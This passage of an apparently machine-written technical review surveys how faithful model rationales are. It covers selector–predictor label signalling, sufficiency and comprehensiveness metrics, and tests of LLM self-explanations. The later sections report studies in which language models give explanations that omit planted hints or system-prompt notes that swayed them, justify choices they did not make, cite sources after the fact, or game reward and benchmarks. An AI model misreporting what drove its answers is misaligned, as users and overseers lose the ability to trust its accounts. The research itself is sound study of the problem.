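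Counting can distinguish the two cases. If the classes are balanced, 80% of the altered beer reviews that begin with a comma are positive. All of the film reviews contain a comma, so its presence does not predict the label, and the correlation exists only among the selected words.

*UNMASK* (2026) finds patterns worth counting by having a language model read unlabelled training texts and propose superficial features that recur in them. The model writes each feature as a true-or-false test that a program can run on any text.

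### Correlations created by selection

*Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) explains how a code can develop from a small accident of selection, even in a dataset where punctuation is unrelated to the label.

Take 500 positive and 500 negative reviews that all contain a comma. An untrained selector reads the whole text, so its choices may differ slightly between the classes. Suppose it picks the comma in 60% of positive reviews and 40% of negative ones. The predictor then receives 300 commas from positive reviews and 200 from negative ones. If g is the selector,

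P(positive | the review contains a comma) = 0.5
P(positive | g selected the comma) = 300/500 = 0.6

The predictor learns to associate commas with positive reviews. This rewards the selector for picking more commas from positive reviews and fewer from negative ones, which strengthens the association. Because the selector, g, chooses the words, the selected words and their labels are not a fair sample of the data, although earlier work treated them as one. In an example that Liu and colleagues admit they cherry-picked, a model's entire rationale for a positive review of a beer's appearance was a full stop.

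Their first test removed accuracy from the selector's objective, so that it selected about 10% of each beer review more or less at random. They then compared three results on the aroma training data:

- A predictor trained on full texts had a high accuracy.
- A predictor trained on the random selections came close to it, with about 95%.
- The full-text predictor got only about 58% right when it received the same random selections.

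Liu and colleagues conclude that the selections contained little sentiment and that the second predictor had learned meaningless patterns. The 58% may be slightly too low, since the full-text predictor had never been trained on fragments. In the 2019 study, a classifier trained on random selections of 10% correctly classified 65.7% of unseen reviews of beers' appearance, which is still far below 95%.

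However, the test does not show that selection created the patterns. The second predictor did much worse on new reviews, so it may have memorised fragments of the training reviews. Repeating the test with masks chosen independently of the text would help separate the two explanations. If training accuracy stayed at 95%, memorisation would be enough to explain that accuracy.

The second test uses an attacker, another selector that tries to fool the predictor by picking words from a negative review that the predictor will label positive, and vice versa. If the predictor has learned that commas are positive, the attacker only needs to pick a comma from a negative review, whereas if it responds to real praise, the review may not contain any. The attacker had a very high success rate against the standard design. Its success is also imperfect evidence of a code, because a review that criticises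 a beer's appearance may praise its taste, which gives the attacker real praise to pick.

The remedy, A2I, trains the predictor to give both classes a probability of 0.5 when it receives the attacker's words. This could also weaken its response to real praise, so Liu and colleagues calculated the effect. Suppose the selector finds a certain kind of praise in a share P₁ of positive reviews, and the attacker finds it in a share P₂ of negative ones. The predictor's probability of "positive" for that praise then settles at

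c = (P₁ + P₂/2) / (P₁ + P₂)

With P₁ = 0.9 and P₂ = 0.3, c is 0.875. As long as P₁ is at least as large as P₂, c is at least 0.75, so praise still counts as positive.

The same formula shows how the remedy works on a code. A comma is available in every review, so P₁ and P₂ are both 1 and c is 0.75. The comma still works as a signal, but praise now gives a better prediction, so the selector moves away from commas. Once only the attacker picks commas, c falls to 0.5. This is consistent with the experiments, in which the attacker's success rate fell to around 50%.

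The table shows F1 scores against human rationales when the models selected about 10% of each text.

| Dataset | Standard design | With A2I |
|---|---|---|
| Beer appearance | 48.8 | 57.8 |
| Beer aroma | 63.7 | 66.6 |
| Beer palate | 58.7 | 62.0 |
| Hotel location | 47.1 | 51.7 |
| Hotel service | 33.5 | 47.1 |
| Hotel cleanliness | 31.6 | 36.4 |

A2I also improved the F1 score in all six beer experiments with longer rationales, and the average gain over the twelve settings was 5.2 points. Liu and colleagues used a single random seed for all the text experiments, so the smaller gains could be due to chance, but chance is unlikely to explain improvements in all twelve settings.

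It is less clear that the gains come from removing correlations that selection created. The beer reviews were "clean" only in that Lei and colleagues had chosen them to weaken the correlations between aspects. Liu and colleagues note that the attacker may pick comments about taste when the task is appearance, and that A2I then teaches the predictor to ignore them. This also improves the rationales, but the correlation between taste and appearance may have been in the data from the start.

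### Controlling the words left out

The 2019 study's remedy for signalling is a complement predictor, a third network that tries to predict the label from the unselected words. If L_p is the ordinary predictor's loss and L_c is the complement predictor's, the selector's objective includes the penalty

max(L_p − L_c + h, 0)

The penalty disappears only when the complement predictor's loss is higher by at least h. In the film example, the complement predictor would receive "Superb cast clever script." and predict the label very well, so the selector would be penalized for picking the comma.

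Yu and colleagues tested this on sentences about beers' appearance, with rationales averaging eight words. They also tried a selector that receives a label predicted from the full text, which makes signalling easier.

| Selector | Accuracy from selected words | Accuracy from unselected words |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 74.3% | 83.1% |
| Standard | 81.4% | 74.6% |
| Standard, with complement predictor | 82.9% | 73.2% |
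| Given the predicted label | 87.0% | 85.8% |
| Given the label, with complement predictor | 85.3% | 73.6% |

The fourth row is a clear example of signalling. The selected words gave almost the same accuracy as the full text (87.1%), but the words left behind were more informative than those left by a random selection. The complement predictor largely fixed this but made little difference to the standard selector.

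Adding a complement predictor does not fully prevent signalling. A selector could pick all the informative words and add a comma only when the review is positive. The complement predictor would fail, as intended, but the ordinary predictor could still rely on the comma. The method also does not correct a poor start to training. In the 2021 comparison on the palate aspect, its F1 score was 50.3, compared with 51.0 for the standard design. The method can make rationales worse when the data itself contains a misleading correlation, because leaving the misleading words unselected would help the complement predictor, which the selector is trained to prevent.

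### Keeping the rationale close to the full text

*Distribution Matching for Rationalization* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) assumes that a classifier should process a good rationale much as it processes the full text. It adds two terms to the predictor's loss. The first penalizes differences between the network's internal features for a batch of full texts and those for their rationales, comparing the averages, the spread and other measures of the distribution's shape. The second trains the predictor to give each rationale the same class probabilities that a teacher network gives the full text.

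The first term makes the punctuation code harder to maintain. Film reviews produce many different features, while a lone comma always produces the same ones, so the two distributions have different spreads. The second term does little to prevent the code, since a predictor that outputs "positive" for a comma agrees with the teacher whenever the review is positive. The teacher gives the predictor a more detailed target than a label, which may help after a poor start. But both terms affect the selector only indirectly, through the predictor.

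Adding distribution matching to an existing method that selects evidence for each class separately raised the F1 score from 59.9 to 64.7 for beer appearance and from 40.1 to 54.3 for aroma. The score rose by only 0.8 points for palate, and by between 1.4 and 2.5 points on three hotel datasets.

Input alignment, a method from 2023, trains a predictor on full texts, freezes it, and then trains the selector to pick words from which both this frozen predictor and the ordinary one give the right label. Because the frozen predictor doesn't change, it cannot learn to treat arbitrary words as signals for a label, and the selector's poor early choices cannot affect it. But it was not trained on fragments, and Feng and colleagues' experiments showed that such models can be confident about a single meaningless word. A selector could learn to exploit this. REAL-X avoids that weakness by training its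 predictor on random selections of words, though the predictor then has to learn from much less informative inputs.

Neither approach removes a correlation that exists in the data. A network trained on full texts will learn that an added comma predicts a positive label, and will then reward the selector for picking the comma.

Liu, Wang and colleagues proposed folded rationalization in 2022, in which the selector and predictor share the network that reads the text. The shared network has to process full texts to select from them, so it is less likely to overfit to a few meaningless words. Adding A2I to folded rationalization raised its F1 score on beer appearance from 50.8 to 57.7, which suggests that sharing a network had not fully solved the problem.

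In *Learnable Game-Theoretic Policy Optimization for Data-Centric Self-Explanation Rationalization*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) object that most research treats these failures one at a time, with some remedies for correlations in the data and others for degeneration. They call for a single account of both. The objection is fair, since a method that passes a test for one failure may still suffer from the other.

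Joint training can fail in a similar way when a model writes its rationale instead of selecting it. *Decodable but Not Faithful* (2026) trained a language model on an artificial task to write a rationale followed by a claim. With ordinary training, all the model's claims were correct, but a classifier that read only its internal representation of the rationale was right 4.69% of the time. Replacing that representation changed the claim in 31% of cases, compared with 73% to 89% for models trained to keep the two consistent.

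## Measuring the faithfulness of a rationale

A classifier can predict the right label and give a single comma as its rationale, so accurate predictions do not show that a rationale is faithful. The usual tests change the text and measure how much the classifier's output shifts.

### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

Let p be the probability that the classifier gives to the class it predicted for the full text. DeYoung and colleagues define the two standard scores as

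sufficiency = p(full text) − p(rationale)
comprehensiveness = p(full text) − p(text without the rationale)

Suppose p is 0.90 for a full review, 0.85 for the rationale alone and 0.40 for the review without the rationale. Sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05, and comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.40 = 0.50. The rationale alone gives nearly the same probability as the full review, and deleting it reverses the label. A good rationale has a low sufficiency score and a high comprehensiveness score.

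Some papers use other scales. Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, subtract the difference from 1, so the sufficiency in this example becomes 0.95 and higher is better. Brinner and Zarrieß use the probability of the correct class instead of the predicted one, which matters whenever the classifier is wrong. Carton and colleagues also rescale both scores by the classifier's output for an empty text:

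normalised sufficiency = (p(rationale) − p(empty)) / (p(full text) − p(empty))
normalised comprehensiveness = (p(full text) − p(text without the rationale)) / (p(full text) − p(empty))

They limit both results to between 0 and 1. If p(empty) is 0.30, the example scores 0.92 and 0.83.

The two tests can also disagree about which of two rationales is better. In the six-word review "Superb acting, not boring, slightly long", the earlier log-odds give these probabilities:

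| Rationale | Alone | Review without it | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| superb | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| not | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.44 |

The classifier gives the full review a 0.99 probability of being positive. As a rationale, "superb" scores much better than "not" on sufficiency but much worse on comprehensiveness, because deleting "not" leaves "boring".

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that such reversals can occur between several common tests. They argue that the tests check different claims. Highlighting a word may mean that it is necessary for the prediction or that it is sufficient, and the highlighting doesn't show which is meant. Evaluators therefore have to choose a test based on how the explanation will be used.

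Their main case is the notice that US lenders must send when they refuse credit. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit raise the log-odds of default by 4, but only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the 4 equally, assigning 2 to each factor, so a notice with two reasons would name late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either of the unnamed factors would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either of the named ones. A test that changes one factor at a time would be more useful to an applicant looking for a mistake in their records. However, when two factors are present and either is enough for the penalty, that test assigns zero to both.

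### ERASER and agreement with people

DeYoung and colleagues presented ERASER at a conference in July 2020. Its seven tasks are:

- judging from an article whether a medical treatment had an effect
- answering yes/no questions from Wikipedia
- classifying film reviews
- checking factual claims
- judging answers to questions about a passage
- answering common-sense questions
- deciding whether one sentence implies or contradicts another

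The texts average from 16 tokens for the sentence pairs to 4,761 for the medical articles.

One way to measure how well a method's rationale agrees with a human annotator's is to count the words they share. If a person marks "the two leads are so good together" and a method selects "so good together", the precision is 1, the recall is 3/7 and the F1 score is 0.60. ERASER also counts matching phrases, where two phrases match if they share more than half of the words they cover together. Here they share only 3/7, so they do not match. Human annotators do not agree perfectly with each other. On the six tasks where DeYoung and colleagues measured their agreement, Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from 0.62 to 0.85.

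ERASER reports agreement with human rationales separately from faithfulness because a method can find the words people choose even if the classifier didn't rely on them. The table compares two ways of scoring words for the same classifier. Agreement is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking. Comprehensiveness is an average over removing different shares of the text, up to 50%.

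| Task | Agreement: attention | Agreement: LIME | Comprehensiveness: attention | Comprehensiveness: LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical articles | 0.506 | 0.014 | −0.002 | 0.006 |
| Yes/no questions | 0.525 | 0.073 | 0.010 | 0.028 |
| Film reviews | 0.417 | 0.280 | 0.129 | 0.187 |
| Factual claims | 0.235 | 0.291 | 0.037 | 0.212 |
| Questions about a passage | 0.244 | 0.208 | 0.036 | 0.213 |
| Common-sense questions | 0.606 | 0.544 | 0.080 | 0.223 |
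| Sentence pairs | 0.395 | 0.513 | 0.105 | 0.437 |

Attention agreed with people better than LIME did on five of the seven tasks, but LIME had better comprehensiveness on all seven, and better sufficiency too. A single combined score would have hidden this difference between the measures.

ERASER has no faithfulness scores for classifiers that select a rationale first, although label signalling means that those rationales need testing as well.

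### Convincing but ignored, faithful but strange

Both tests can show that a convincing rationale is unfaithful. Suppose the rationale for a review is "the two leads are so good together", but the classifier uses only the "8/10" at the end. If the classifier assigns a probability of 0.95 to the review and 0.50 to any text without a score, the phrase has a sufficiency of 0.95 − 0.50 = 0.45 and a comprehensiveness of 0.95 − 0.95 = 0.

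On the medical articles in ERASER, attention may have agreed with people without being faithful to the classifier. Its ranking of words matched the words people had marked far better than chance, which would give an agreement of 0.014, but deleting the top-ranked words left the average prediction unchanged. However, the classifier was poor, with an F1 score of 0.43, so it may have made little use of the articles.

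Low comprehensiveness does not prove that a classifier ignored the rationale. Carton and colleagues give the example of an online comment with two insults, only one of which the annotators marked. Deleting the marked insult lowered the probability of "personal attack" by just 0.001, because the other insult remained. The marked insult alone was enough for the prediction.

Conversely, a rationale can score well but make no sense to people. Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026), in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, trained a classifier to predict whether the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation. They extracted rationales with MaRC, the mask-learning method described earlier, and with ISR, which tries several attribution methods on each text and keeps the selection whose removal changes the prediction most. MaRC's rationales scored 0.61 for normalised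 sufficiency and 0.78 for normalised comprehensiveness, compared with 0.25 and 0.45 for random selections.

A legal expert then read the rationales for ten cases in which the court had found a violation, and judged whether they supported that outcome and whether they were enough to establish it. MaRC's rationales failed on both counts in seven cases, and ISR's in nine. Many were fragments such as "stated that, based" or "000.8. on 28". Another expert usually selected whole paragraphs that told the story in order.

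The scores suggest that the classifier responded to much of what MaRC selected. If so, the expert's objection is to the classifier, not to MaRC. But MaRC searches for selections that do well on these same two tests, so it might have found fragments that happen to push the classifier's output in the right direction, as in the experiments that reduced a question to the word "did". Ten cases and one reader are also a small sample.

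### Why longer rationales score better

A rationale that contains the whole text has a perfect sufficiency of 0. Deleting it leaves an empty text, so its comprehensiveness is usually close to the maximum. Adding words to a shorter selection improves its scores in the same way, even when the words are random. If a review's log-odds are 3 and every word contributes equally, a selection of 20% of the words has log-odds of 0.6, and one of 80% has 2.4.

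| Share selected | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.31 | 0.04 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.31 |

The longer selection does better on both scores, although neither contains any information about which words matter.

Length may have influenced the comparison in the legal study. MaRC's rationales for the ten cases contained 5,183 tokens, more than the expert's 3,959, while ISR's fragments in the published example are only about five tokens long. To control for length, Namazov and colleagues removed fixed fractions of the text and retrained the classifier. In this test, raw attention weights did best and ISR did better than MaRC, although MaRC had been ahead on both normalised scores.

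Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found the same bias in a test for language models. The test, which Zhixue Zhao and Boxuan Shan proposed in 2024, keeps each word with a probability equal to its attribution score. It then measures how close the model's predictions stay to those for the full prompt. If a method gives every word a high score, the test keeps more words, so the method tends to look more faithful.

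Huang and Chan correct this by raising every score to a power α, chosen so that all methods keep the same expected share of words. For example, scores of 0.81, 0.09, 0.09 and 0.01 keep one word in four on average. With α = 0.5, they become 0.9, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1, which keep an average of 1.6 words in four. The ranking of the words by score does not change. Huang and Chan repeat the test for shares from 5% to 95% and take the area under the curve. The table shows sufficiency for film reviews classified by Llama-3.1-8B, where a higher score is better. Grad-ELLM is their own attribution method.

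| Method | Words kept, original test | Original score | Controlled score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 | 0.590 |
| Random scores | 80 | 0.132 | 0.551 |
| Integrated Gradients | 18 | 0.089 | 0.585 |
| DeepLIFT | 20 | 0.087 | 0.574 |
| Saliency | 21 | 0.087 | 0.568 |
| Input × gradient | 19 | 0.086 | 0.570 |
| Attention | 17 | 0.052 | 0.603 |
| Value Zeroing | 8 | 0.032 | 0.592 |

Random scores came second in the original test but last with the control, which also moved the two lowest-ranked methods to the top. Random scores also had the lowest average sufficiency over five datasets, both for Llama and for another model, Mistral-7B. The other methods are too close for their exact order to mean much.

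The control made less difference to comprehensiveness. For Llama, random scores still beat three of the eight real methods on average, including attention. This average depends heavily on BoolQ, where comprehensiveness ranged from 1.56 to 2.40, while it never exceeded 0.82 on the other four datasets. Without BoolQ, random scores beat only one method, and Grad-ELLM falls from first place to fourth. Huang and Chan also gave Grad-ELLM an advantage by trying several settings on the same test to choose how many of the model's layers it used.

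### How the surrounding text affects sufficiency

Sufficiency is the label's probability given the full text minus its probability given the rationale alone, so it depends on the full text as much as on the rationale. If the label's probability is 0.85 given the rationale alone, sufficiency is 0.05 when the probability given the full text is 0.90, and −0.25 when it is 0.60. The rationale alone supports the label equally in both cases, but in the second case the other words lower the label's probability.

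In *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025) therefore call the score "contextual impact". They tested whether it identifies informative human rationales, using six datasets and four small language models. If it does, models should easily learn to recognise rationales with low scores, and should predict better when trained to attend to them. They found no reliable relationship between the score and either outcome. Training on the rationales raised average performance in only 27 of 56 combinations of model and task.

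They also compared the 10% of texts with the highest scores to the 10% with the lowest. They expected low scores to go with correct predictions, but usually found the reverse. For BERT models trained with rationales, accuracy was 62 percentage points higher on the high-scoring texts in one task and 15 points higher in another. For ModernBERT, accuracy was almost the same on both groups in one task and slightly higher on the low-scoring texts in another.

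Kamp and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the score captures how the rationale and its context interact. But much of the result may follow from arithmetic, because they use the probability of the correct label. With two classes, a score of 0.6 requires the full text to give the correct label a probability of at least 0.6, so the prediction must be right, while a score of −0.6 requires a probability of at most 0.4, so the prediction must be wrong. They took the scores from models trained without rationales, but models trained with rationales would probably make many of the same predictions. The new name still suits the score better than the old one.

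On a hate-speech dataset with several annotators per text, the words that at least one annotator had marked scored better on sufficiency than the words that all of them had marked. Kamp and colleagues suggest that the disputed words are informative. But the larger selection also retains more of the text, so the result may be another effect of length.

### Human rationales in cancer reports

Experts' rationales for a medical diagnosis are about as plausible as rationales can be. Metzner, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested whether they are also useful for training a classifier in *Can Human Clinical Rationales Improve the Performance and Explainability*. They used 128,649 pathology reports from three US cancer registries and 99,125 rationales that specialists had highlighted in them. The classifier had to identify which of 69 parts of the body a cancer had started in. Reports averaged 579 words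 and rationales 14.

They trained two versions of a medical language model on 87,252 reports, then added either more reports or rationales as separate, short training examples. They also tried filtering out rationales with low sufficiency, on the reversed scale where higher is better. They tested all versions on the same 22,012 reports. The F1 score gives rare cancer sites the same weight as common ones.

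| Training data | Accuracy: basic | F1: basic | Accuracy: with phrase attention | F1: with phrase attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports only | 0.885 | 0.567 | 0.900 | 0.597 |
| Plus 96,679 rationales | 0.888 | 0.571 | 0.904 | 0.617 |
| Plus 94,176 rationales, sufficiency above 0.2 | 0.890 | 0.586 | 0.904 | 0.620 |
| Plus 80,950 rationales, sufficiency above 0.817 | 0.888 | 0.580 | 0.904 | 0.610 |
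| Plus 96,679 more reports | 0.903 | 0.611 | 0.908 | 0.625 |

Adding rationales helped a little, but adding the same number of reports helped more on every measure. The stricter sufficiency filter gave lower F1 scores than the looser one, so the sufficiency score did not reliably show which rationales were worth keeping. When Metzner and colleagues added only 100 to 1,000 rationales for each of ten common cancer sites, overall performance generally fell.

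They conclude that annotators should label more reports if the aim is accuracy, but that rationales can still help when no more reports are available. Models trained with rationales also focused slightly more on the words specialists marked, which improved plausibility.

The comparison may exaggerate the advantage of extra reports. Specialists highlighted rationales when they disagreed with the software's diagnosis, so the original training reports were unusual. The extra reports came from the general collection, as did most of the test reports.

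In another experiment, the classifier barely needed the highlighted words. When trained on reports with the rationales deleted, it reached accuracies of 0.881 and 0.900, almost the same as when trained on full reports. Accuracy was lower after training on rationales alone, at 0.801 and 0.780, partly because the test still used full reports. The rest of a pathology report evidently contains enough evidence for most diagnoses, so a specialist's highlight can be medically correct even if the classifier didn't rely on it.

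### What to fix before testing

Whoever runs a test should choose the length of the rationales before seeing any results. When a method scores every word, ERASER offers two options: select as many of the highest-scoring words as people marked on average in that dataset, or average the results over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words. Averaging is safer for comparing methods, since the best method at one length may not be the best at another.

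The **masking method** determines what the classifier receives in place of the removed words. Kamp and colleagues got similar scores from deleting words and from masking them, but Carter and colleagues had found that deletion changed predictions more. Deletion and masking can both produce inputs unlike the training data. If the ranking of two rationales depends on the masking method, the test does not show which is more faithful.

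A score also needs a baseline. Carton and colleagues describe a classifier of online comments that predicted "no attack" even for an empty text. Annotators had marked nothing in the harmless comment "makes sense . have a good one .", and this empty rationale got a sufficiency of 0.971 on the reversed scale. Normalising by the empty text exposes such cases. A further check is to score random selections of the same length, which shows how much of a score comes from retaining any words at all.

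Finally, rationales in a comparison should explain the same trained model. Carton and colleagues scored human rationales with four types of model. On five of six datasets, the rationales were less sufficient for RoBERTa, the most accurate model, than for logistic regression or a random forest. One likely reason is that a weak model's probabilities change little no matter which words one deletes, so almost any rationale looks sufficient.

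The model's developer may also have trained it to do well on the test. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, greatly improved a model's sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores without changing its predictions or explanations on ordinary texts. This was possible because rationales, texts without their rationales, and full texts all look different, so a model can respond differently to each. They also inflated scores on EVAL-X, the test designed to catch label signalling. An outside auditor can make this harder by keeping the masking method secret until the developer has handed over the finished model.

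## Rationales that language models report for themselves

The easiest way to get a rationale from a language model is to ask for one. For example, a user can have the model label a film review, then ask it to quote the words it relied on. This takes one extra query and works even when the model returns only text. The model can also name a source, such as a retrieved document or the user's suggestion.

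### A second output

The model first produces the label from the review. It then produces the quotation, using the review, the label and the request for an explanation as input. The second step need not depend on the same words as the first. A model that labelled a review positive because of "8/10" could quote "so good together", since people usually give that kind of reason.

Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, measured how far language models' explanations can diverge from what influenced their answers. Each of 2,116 multiple-choice questions came with a sentence stating that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. The sentence raised the rate at which three models chose that option by 64 to 68 percentage points. But the explanations credited the expert in at most 1.8% of cases in three of the four models tested, and in 6.4% in the fourth. Eftekharizadeh also looked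 inside the models for signs that the computation behind an explanation used the expert's opinion without the explanation mentioning it, but could not establish whether it did.

Some models also justify choices they never made. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had fifteen models choose the better of two responses, then told them they had picked the other one and asked why it was better. Nine models accepted the false statement at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six between 4.1% and 33.0%. DeepSeek-R1's rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7% when its first answer contained only a label, so it had probably been catching the error by rereading its reasons. Six models caught nearly every error whether or not their first answer included reasons. A model that accepts the error may be deferring to the user, but its justification cannot describe how it chose, because it defends the response the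 model rejected.

*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that language models have no access to information about how they made a prediction. Even if this is true, a model could learn which inputs usually change its answers and report those, so experiments are needed to determine how accurate its reports are.

### Testing quoted words

Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, proposed testing these rationales by removing the words a model called important, since it should not be able to make the same prediction without them. The results depended on the model, the task and the kind of explanation.

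Brandl and Eberle (2024), in *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification*, obtained fairly encouraging results. They asked four open models to classify film reviews and news articles about forced labour, and to quote their evidence whenever the label was right. Masking the quoted words weakened the predictions at least as much as masking the words people had marked. In the early stages of masking, it also weakened them more than masking the words ranked highest by two gradient-based methods, which often selected formatting tokens such as the start-of-text marker.

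The comparison with the gradient-based methods was uneven. Brandl and Eberle tested which of the quoted words had the largest effect and masked those first. Masking the quoted words in random order had a weaker effect. The models had therefore quoted some influential words, but Brandl and Eberle had to identify them by testing.

Checking only whether the label changes can also be misleading. In *Evaluating the Reliability of Self-Explanations in Large Language Models* (2024), hiding an entire film review changed the label only half the time. One model labelled every hidden review negative, so if it had already labelled a review negative, removing even a perfectly faithful rationale could not change the label. Log-odds are more informative, if the model returns them.

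### Naming a source

A citation can be correct because the document supports the answer, yet unfaithful because the model did not get the answer from that document. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) gives the example of a model that learned in training that Berlin is the capital of Germany and then looks for a document that agrees.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, tested this with a model that answered questions from five passages and cited one passage per sentence. They copied four words of its answer into a passage it had not cited and ran the model again. In one case, the model had correctly cited an article on Heath Ledger for the statement that Ledger played the Joker. After they added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited that summary instead.

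The model cited the altered passage for 9% to 15% of claims on three Wikipedia-based datasets and 3% on a web-based one. Three versions of the model that other researchers had trained to search for correct answers had broadly similar rates. The model may have read the planted words, since they contain part of the answer, but it did not need them because it had given the answer without them.

### Influence, omissions and false attributions

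In *Did the Model Use That?* (October 2026), Zhou, Sang and colleagues tested whether models report relying on information when, and only when, they did rely on it. They mostly used trivia questions accompanied by a user's suggestion, which could be right or wrong. The model had to end its answer with a line naming any information it had relied on, or "none".

To measure influence, they compared the model's answer with four new answers to the same question without the suggestion. Let c be the number of those four that match the suggestion. The suggestion is

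- influential if the original answer matches it and c is 0 or 1
- non-influential if the original answer does not match it, or if c is 3 or 4
- unscored if the original answer matches it and c is 2

For example, a user suggested that Patrick Duffy played J.R. Ewing in *Dallas*, and the model agreed. Without the suggestion, it answered "Bobby Ewing" all four times, so the suggestion was influential. Another user suggested that a game of Monopoly has 32 houses. The model agreed, but it also answered 32 all four times without the suggestion, so this one was non-influential.

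A rationale contains an omission if it leaves out information that influenced the answer, and a false attribution if it cites information that did not. The table shows the four possible outcomes for 200 hypothetical answers.

| Suggestion | Model credits it | Model reports "none" |
|---|---|---|
| Influential (50) | 43 accurate | 7 omissions |
| Non-influential (150) | 21 false attributions | 129 accurate |

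The omission rate is 7/50 and the false-attribution rate is 21/150, both 14%. Balanced accuracy, calculated like balanced fidelity, is the average of 43/50 and 129/150, or 0.86. A model that always reported "none" would score 0.50. The error rates do not show how far to trust a particular statement. In this example, 33% of the statements that credit the suggestion are false (21 of 64), compared with 5% of those that report "none" (7 of 136).

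Eleven commercial models did poorly on 1,708 questions, with balanced accuracies between 0.50 and 0.66. Nine of them credited only 1% to 31% of influential suggestions. GPT-5 mini credited 71% of influential suggestions but also 65% of non-influential ones, so its statements contained little information about which suggestions had influenced it. GPT-5.5 did best, crediting 55% of influential suggestions and 23% of non-influential ones.

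### Counterfactual training

Zhou and colleagues then trained four open models to make better reports:

1. The model answers questions that come with a user's suggestion, a retrieved passage, a tool's output or another AI's answer.
2. It answers each question four times without that information, which shows whether the information was influential.
3. A program replaces the model's statement of reliance with the correct one and leaves the rest of the response unchanged.
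4. The model trains on the corrected responses.

The table shows error rates for user suggestions on new questions, before and after training.

| Model | Omissions | False attributions | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 100% → 14% | 1% → 14% | 0.49 → 0.86 |
| Qwen3-14B | 19% → 6% | 21% → 14% | 0.80 → 0.90 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 66% → 7% | 14% → 20% | 0.60 → 0.87 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 56% → 19% | 19% → 12% | 0.62 → 0.85 |

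Omissions fell in all four models, though false attributions rose in two. Training Qwen3-8B on randomly shuffled statements left its balanced accuracy at 0.50, so learning the format was not enough. After it was trained to acknowledge the suggestion in its reasoning, its balanced accuracy was 0.74 in the reasoning but still 0.50 in the final statement.

*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) uses a similar criterion as a reward in reinforcement learning. After training with a simplified version of that reward, Qwen3-8B scored 0.51 on Zhou and colleagues' test. The suggestion did not influence about 79% of the model's answers during training, so the model could earn most of the reward by never citing the suggestion as an influence.

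The overall scores overstate what the trained models learned, because a simple rule that credits the suggestion whenever the answer matches it already reaches a balanced accuracy of 0.76 to 0.89. The rule does well because models rarely give a suggested wrong answer unless the suggestion influenced them, but users can already see whether an answer matches their suggestion. Among matching answers, where the rule is no better than chance, training raised the score from 0.49 to 0.77 for Qwen3-8B, from 0.68 to 0.82 for Qwen3-14B and from 0.64 to 0.74 for the DeepSeek model based on Qwen. These gains are smaller, but they are better evidence that the models learned to report whether a suggestion influenced their answer.

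These results are not evidence of introspection, and Zhou and colleagues do not claim that they are. Among answers that matched the suggestion, a classifier that saw only the question and the suggestion ranked cases where the suggestion had influenced the answer above cases where it had not 78% of the time. Adding the model's statement raised this to 87%. The trained models may partly have learned which questions they are unlikely to know the answer to.

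Qwen3-8B made both the *Dallas* and Monopoly errors after training. It reported "none" for J.R. Ewing and credited the user for the 32 houses. In the Monopoly case, its reasoning had correctly credited its own knowledge of the game, but its final line was "I would not have given this answer without it". When the reasoning contained a draft of the final statement, the final statement contradicted that draft in 26% of responses after training, compared with 2% before.

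### How far the improvement carried over

The next table gives Qwen3-8B's balanced accuracy for different types of information. The last three did not appear in training.

| Type of information | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| User's suggestion | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Tool's output | 0.72 | 0.84 |
| Another AI's answer | 0.56 | 0.81 |
| Tag attached to the question (new) | 0.51 | 0.75 |
| User who claims expertise (new) | 0.68 | 0.79 |
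| Note in the system prompt (new) | 0.62 | 0.63 |

The improvement carried over to two of the three new types, but it shrank when Zhou and colleagues reworded the information, from 0.24 to 0.04 for tags and from 0.11 to 0.08 for claimed expertise. This was partly because the untrained model did better with the new wording. Training also helped with longer passages written to argue for wrong answers, taken from another benchmark. Balanced accuracy on these rose from 0.66 to between 0.77 and 0.84.

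The clearest failure involved the system prompt, which contains the developer's hidden instructions and is what a user is least able to check. When a neutral note in the system prompt stated a wrong answer, the trained model answered correctly only 1% of the time. Yet it credited such notes in only 2% of the cases where they influenced its answer.

Training on user suggestions alone made reports about other influences less accurate. Balanced accuracy for tool outputs fell from 0.72 to 0.53 because the model had learned to credit either the user or nothing. When a prompt contained two conflicting pieces of information, the full training raised Qwen3-8B's balanced accuracy from 0.64 to 0.75. However, both Qwen models credited another AI's answer in only 8% to 9% of the cases where it influenced them.

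### Agreement with a linear classifier

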